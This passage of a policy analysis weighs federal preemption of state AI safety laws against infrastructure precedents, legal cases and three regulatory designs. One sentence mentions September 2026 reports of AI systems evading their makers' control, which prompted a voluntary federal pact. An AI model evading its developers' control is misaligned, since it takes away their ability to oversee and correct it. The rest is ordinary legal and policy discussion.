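Backstop approval has the worst record on speed, because FERC has never issued a permit under its power over transmission lines. A data center developer would have to wait for a refusal and then apply again to the federal government, and by then it might have found another county. Backstop approval can also provoke a backlash before it produces any permits, as it did when farmers fought the Energy Department's proposed corridor along the Grain Belt route.

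Most gas pipelines get an exclusive federal permit fairly quickly. But the permit's main advantages, a single siting decision and the power to condemn land, matter less to a data center developer. States would still control retail power and many environmental permits unless Congress took away those powers too, and opponents of gas pipelines have used the remaining permits to delay projects for years. The closest a data center has come so far to an exclusive federal permit is the approval of a project near Boulder City. On December 2, the project still faced legal and environmental scrutiny after an appeals board ruling, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026).

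## How much of the infrastructure record carries over to AI safety laws?

A town that refuses a cell tower deprives outsiders of the coverage the tower would have given them. A state AI safety law regulates a product that companies sell nationwide, and the harm the law aims to prevent could also fall mostly on people in other states. So the infrastructure record is a fairly good guide to how a federal override would work, but a weaker one to whether an override is justified.

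### Costs and benefits outside the state

A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so users and shareholders across the country share the cost of complying with California's rules, though most of them can't vote there. A state that can spread costs to outsiders may demand too much, which is an argument for preemption. The argument is strongest when a state keeps a product off the market. As Fu and Phillips-Robins note, New York's 2025 bill would have barred companies from releasing models in the state if the models posed "unreasonable" risks of deadly or costly incidents. The laws states have enacted mostly require plans and reports, which a company can supply without holding back a model.

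The benefits cross state lines too. California has about 12% of the US population, so if a catastrophe could strike anyone in the country with equal probability, Californians would get about 12% of the protection that SB 53 provides. A state that counts only its own residents' safety will regulate too little, and a state with no law exposes people in other states to risks from models trained there. This is a good argument for federal safety rules but a poor one for forbidding stricter state rules, because it implies that states will usually be too lax.

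A state's share of the cost partly determines which mistake it is more likely to make. California would lose more jobs and tax revenue than Illinois if its rules drove developers away, because many of the leading ones are based there.

### What the pork case allows

The Constitution lets a state impose substantial costs on businesses in other states. The U.S. Supreme Court case *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) concerned a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in spaces too small to turn around in. California imports almost all its pork, so the producers argued that out-of-state farmers would pay most of the cost.

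The pork producers lost on two arguments. The first was that a state may not pass a law with large effects on commerce elsewhere. According to *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, the justices rejected that argument unanimously. The vote was close on the second, which relied on the *Pike* test, under which a court may strike down a law whose burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. The Federalist Society notes that Chief Justice Roberts and three other justices thought the producers had alleged a substantial burden and would have sent the *Pike* claim back to a lower court. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That California Pork Regulations Do Not Violate the Dormant Commerce Clause*, Roberts also counted a majority willing to apply the test to laws that treat in-state and out-of-state companies alike.

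An AI developer could therefore still bring a *Pike* challenge, but it would probably lose. Publishing a risk framework costs little compared with training a frontier model, and the local benefit is a lower chance of mass deaths. A state would have a weaker case if it regulated a model that nobody could use there, since California's pork law covers only sales within the state. The main duties in SB 53 have perhaps an 80% chance of surviving such a challenge. Companies that want a single national rule will probably need Congress to write it.

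### Congress rarely preempts without a federal replacement

Six patterns recur in the record on infrastructure and earlier technologies. Each rests on a handful of cases, so the percentages given for them here are rough judgments.

When Congress took decisions about radio emissions, gas pipelines and pipeline safety away from states, it assigned those decisions to a federal agency. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 is a partial exception because it cut federal regulation of airlines while banning state rules. But Bullock (2025) points out in *AI Federalism* that the ban was narrow. States kept their laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning and pilot licensing, whereas the 2025 moratorium would have stopped them from enforcing almost any rule aimed at AI. The federal law on medical devices has a very broad preemption clause, but it also sets up an elaborate federal system for regulating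 the devices.

AI legislation has followed the pattern since the Senate's 99–1 vote, as the main House texts of 2026 paired preemption with duties for developers. But the timing is different for AI. Bullock argues that nobody could have sensibly divided authority over electricity five or ten years after its invention, and that Congress usually settled such questions in stages. He also accepts that premature state rules can become hard to undo, which is a legitimate reason for Congress to act early.

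If Congress preempts state AI safety laws by the end of 2028, there is about a 90% chance that the same statute will put binding safety duties on frontier developers. There is about a 35% chance that those duties will begin as soon as states lose their powers. The June draft would have left a one-year gap between the two.

### Opposition moves to the powers that states keep

New York had no power to reject a pipeline's route, so it denied the pipeline a water permit. States that lost their authority over AI safety would also keep other powers, such as those over child protection and their own purchasing.

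A Utah bill suggests how a state might use exceptions to federal preemption. HB 286, which Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed in 2026, would have required large frontier developers to publish a safety plan, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Those whose chatbots had a million monthly users and could foreseeably reach minors would also have needed a child protection plan. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar new state requirements like the safety plan but preserve state rules that protect minors. If the Act passed, Utah could try to put broader safety requirements into the child protection plan, and developers could sue over whether they belonged there.

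Saved powers would still be less useful to supporters of AI safety laws than to pipeline opponents, who can stop a project by blocking a single permit or causing enough delay. Supporters of AI safety laws want developers to do things like plan for catastrophic risks and report incidents, and a rule about minors is a poor way to require that. At least three states would probably (85%) pass laws on AI developers under their remaining powers within two years of a ceiling, but those laws would be unlikely (20%) to restore most of the lost duties on catastrophic risk.

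### Unclear boundaries bring years of litigation

In 2009 a court decided that a state that refused a power line had not "withheld approval" of it, and Congress took 12 years to correct the statute. The AI proposals contain terms that are at least as unclear, including "new", which the FRONTIER Act does not define.

Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* examines the wording of the White House's March framework, which would preempt state laws that impose an "undue burden". That phrase comes from the *Pike* line of cases, but *Pike* weighs the burden on commerce against the state's interests, while the framework mentions only the burden on AI. The framework would save laws that are "generally applicable", a phrase courts use in religious freedom cases. A law requiring bias audits of hiring software could be preempted or saved, because it enforces a general ban on discrimination through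 a rule specific to AI. Saved laws may also protect people less than they appear to. In lawsuits over suicides and violence, chatbot developers have argued that their products are services, which product liability law does not cover.

A federal floor would raise a different question, posed by Broadband Breakfast, of who decides whether a state law is "more protective". If a state required fewer reports than the federal law but more detail in each, it would not be obvious whether the state law was more protective.

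In June 2026, 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that the tech industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the House draft's preemption clause in court. xAI's suits against Colorado and Minnesota make that warning credible. But AI developers may have less reason to sue than pipeline companies did. A pipeline company needs to know its rights before it starts digging, while filing a report often costs an AI developer less than fighting a case. When developers do sue, delay will matter more than it did for pipelines, because several generations of models would come and go during a three-year case. A preemption clause with any of these phrases would very likely (90%) be in court within a year of enactment, and courts would probably (70%) not have settled its main boundary after three years.

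### Uniform rules age unless someone must update them

The FCC's radio limits have lasted 30 years without an adequate review. An AI law could become outdated much sooner because AI changes faster. The threshold of 10^26 operations is clearly vulnerable to this.

However, some AI duties would stay current longer than a radio limit. A developer that must publish and follow a risk framework can revise it whenever its models change, without waiting for a regulator. The parts of an AI safety law most likely to go out of date are the thresholds, the list of incidents that companies must report and the standards that auditors apply.

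An expiry date, like the three-year limit in the June draft, would make Congress revisit the subject but would not ensure any improvement. Congress repeatedly extended its three-year ban on internet access taxes and made it permanent in 2016. If nobody had a duty to review the ceiling, there is about a 75% chance that the thresholds and the incident list would be unchanged after five years. An expiry date might reduce that to about 50%.

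### Federal safety rules tighten mainly after disasters

The federal pipeline valve rules and the mandatory grid standards both followed disasters. Fu and Phillips-Robins give older examples. Fatal crashes between military and civilian aircraft led Congress to create a federal aviation agency in 1958, and reactor accidents in Idaho and Michigan in the 1960s helped persuade it to set up an independent nuclear regulator. But Congress required nutrition labels without any single disaster to prompt it.

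Alarming AI incidents have so far produced a milder federal response. In September 2026, after reports of AI systems evading their makers' control, President Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. The administration has not said how it will monitor the pact, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. California, New York and Illinois, by contrast, passed binding laws before any AI catastrophe.

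Learning from disasters is a bad way to regulate pipelines, but each explosion affects only one area, and regulators can fix the rule before the next. An AI catastrophe could be far larger. Incident reports might give enough warning to avoid one if someone in government reads them and can act on them. If Congress adopts a national standard, there is about a 75% chance that nobody will substantially tighten it in the first five years unless an AI incident causes deaths or very large losses.

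### One national rule works best where an expert regulator already exists

Grid reliability standards became binding quickly because NERC already had experts and written standards. The Food and Drug Administration employs thousands of scientists, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at reactors. The FCC, by contrast, had little medical expertise when it had to defend its radiation limits.

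The closest federal equivalent for AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, gives a figure of $15 million. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year in pay and overhead, $10 million would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing. PHMSA has about five times as many people for inspection and enforcement alone.

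The center also lacks stable leadership. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of the center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has run it since. By August the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress was asking why.

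In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. Some people hope the move will bring the center more influence and money. Critics worry officials could alter or suppress its findings to suit the industry. That risk would matter more under a ceiling, because states could not make up for suppressed findings by requiring companies to disclose more.

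Congress has shown some interest in expanding the center. In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to authorize $20 million a year (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient". He offered amendments to authorize $100 million and to end the cap on how many critical technical experts the center may hire, but withdrew both. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

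Private auditors could supply some of the missing expertise, much as industry engineers do for the grid. But those engineers already had NERC standards to apply. On December 1, 2026, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a Washington panel that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia raised a second problem, the conflict of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

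States don't obviously have more expertise than the federal government. Their current laws take less expertise to enforce, though, because checking that a company has published a plan is easier than judging whether the plan is good enough. If Congress enacted the July version of the FRONTIER Act in 2027 without a large increase in funding, the Commerce Department would probably (75%) miss the 180-day deadline for its rules on licensing auditors.

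### The case for uniformity

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the best argument for a single standard. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, told a House subcommittee that companies will follow the strictest large states' rules nationwide, which prevents other states from testing lighter regulation. He also argued that federal officials have technical expertise and classified information that states lack, and he wants NIST and its AI center to oversee frontier models.

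Thierer is right that a few states can set national policy, since a framework that a developer publishes for California is available to everyone. But Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude from past cases that Congress should override an outlier state's rule only if the rule is also flawed and likely to become the national standard. California is hardly an outlier, because New York and Illinois have similar laws, and supporters of preemption have said more about the number of state laws than about harm from these three. The argument about expertise is sound in principle, but the center cannot yet do the job.

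Thierer cites the Telecommunications Act of 1996 among the laws that brought uniformity and certainty to technology markets. For cell towers, though, the Act left the first decision to towns and set a uniform rule only for radio emissions, and those limits are now outdated. The Act is therefore a better precedent for limiting what states may demand of AI companies than for removing states from AI safety altogether. Thierer accepts that Congress might need "light-touch" federal rules, including transparency requirements, and those could look a lot like SB 53.

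On the December panel, Schruers said that the objective was not preemption "for its own sake" and that the real question was whether the country had a harmonized approach. His example was laws that make online services verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they can use to do it. Those requirements do conflict, but they come from online safety laws, and the three AI safety laws contain nothing like them. Schruers also worries about conflicting definitions and small businesses, but the three laws put their heaviest duties only on large developers, as Utah's failed bill would have.

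CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, of which CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone, so it provides little evidence about the cost of three laws on catastrophic risk.

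### The case for state authority

Fiefia told the same panel that states had acted because Congress had not, and called them "laboratories of democracy". The pipeline record supports him only modestly, since most states did not quickly copy California's testing order after San Bruno. State AI laws support him better, because New York and Illinois adopted much of California's approach and tightened parts of it, and the House sponsors then borrowed from all three states.

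He also criticized a three-year ban on state laws, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". This is a strong objection to a federal rule that stays the same for three years, but it is weaker if a capable regulator can revise the rule in the meantime.

Fiefia would nevertheless leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, while states kept control over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. State AI safety laws deal with those catastrophic risks, so he and Schruers may disagree less about the final arrangement than about what states should do until Congress acts. The White House objected even to interim action. In February 2026 it wrote to the leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, probably in part because of the letter. This suggests that federal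 pressure can stop some state laws without preempting them.

Alan Butler, who leads the privacy group EPIC, wants Congress to identify the strongest state protections and match them. Courts could then use ordinary conflict preemption to resolve direct contradictions between state and federal law. A strong national rule can win over people who distrust preemption, as the nutrition labeling law did. But conflict preemption can also defeat stricter state requirements, as it did in *Geier*, so Butler's approach would need a savings clause that protects them. In *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) also favors sharing power, arguing that oversight by several governments is more resilient than a single uniform rule.

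### Three designs, now and in five years

The table assumes that Congress acts in 2027, after New York's law and most of Illinois's have taken effect. The ceiling imposes the duties in the July version of the FRONTIER Act and displaces existing state laws. The floor imposes the same duties but lets states keep or adopt stricter ones.

| Design | First day | Five years on |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Weakens duties | Weakens them further (90% likely) |
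| Ceiling | Weakens duties until the federal ones begin | Standardizes duties, but leaves them weaker than state law would have been (65%) |
| Floor | Leaves state duties in place | Strengthens duties and partly standardizes them (80%) |

Under a moratorium, some developers would keep publishing safety frameworks, as several did before any law required it. But no government could penalize a company for ignoring its framework or hiding an incident. This gap in oversight would grow as models became more capable, unless customers or insurers required more than the law did.

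A ceiling would do better once its federal duties began, because every state would then have the 72-hour reporting deadline and the largest developers would face outside judgments of their safeguards. Trahan's office defended the June draft by arguing that letting state attorneys general enforce the rules means the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". That is true of enforcement, but only Congress and the Commerce Department could update the rules. The prediction of weaker duties after five years deserves only moderate confidence, because the center may grow and states might not have used their power to tighten the rules.

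A federal floor would also become outdated, but states could add to it while Congress or the Commerce Department updated it. Companies would lose the guarantee of a single rule, though one compliance program could satisfy every state as long as their rules did not conflict. The main risk is that Congress could later turn the floor into a ceiling.
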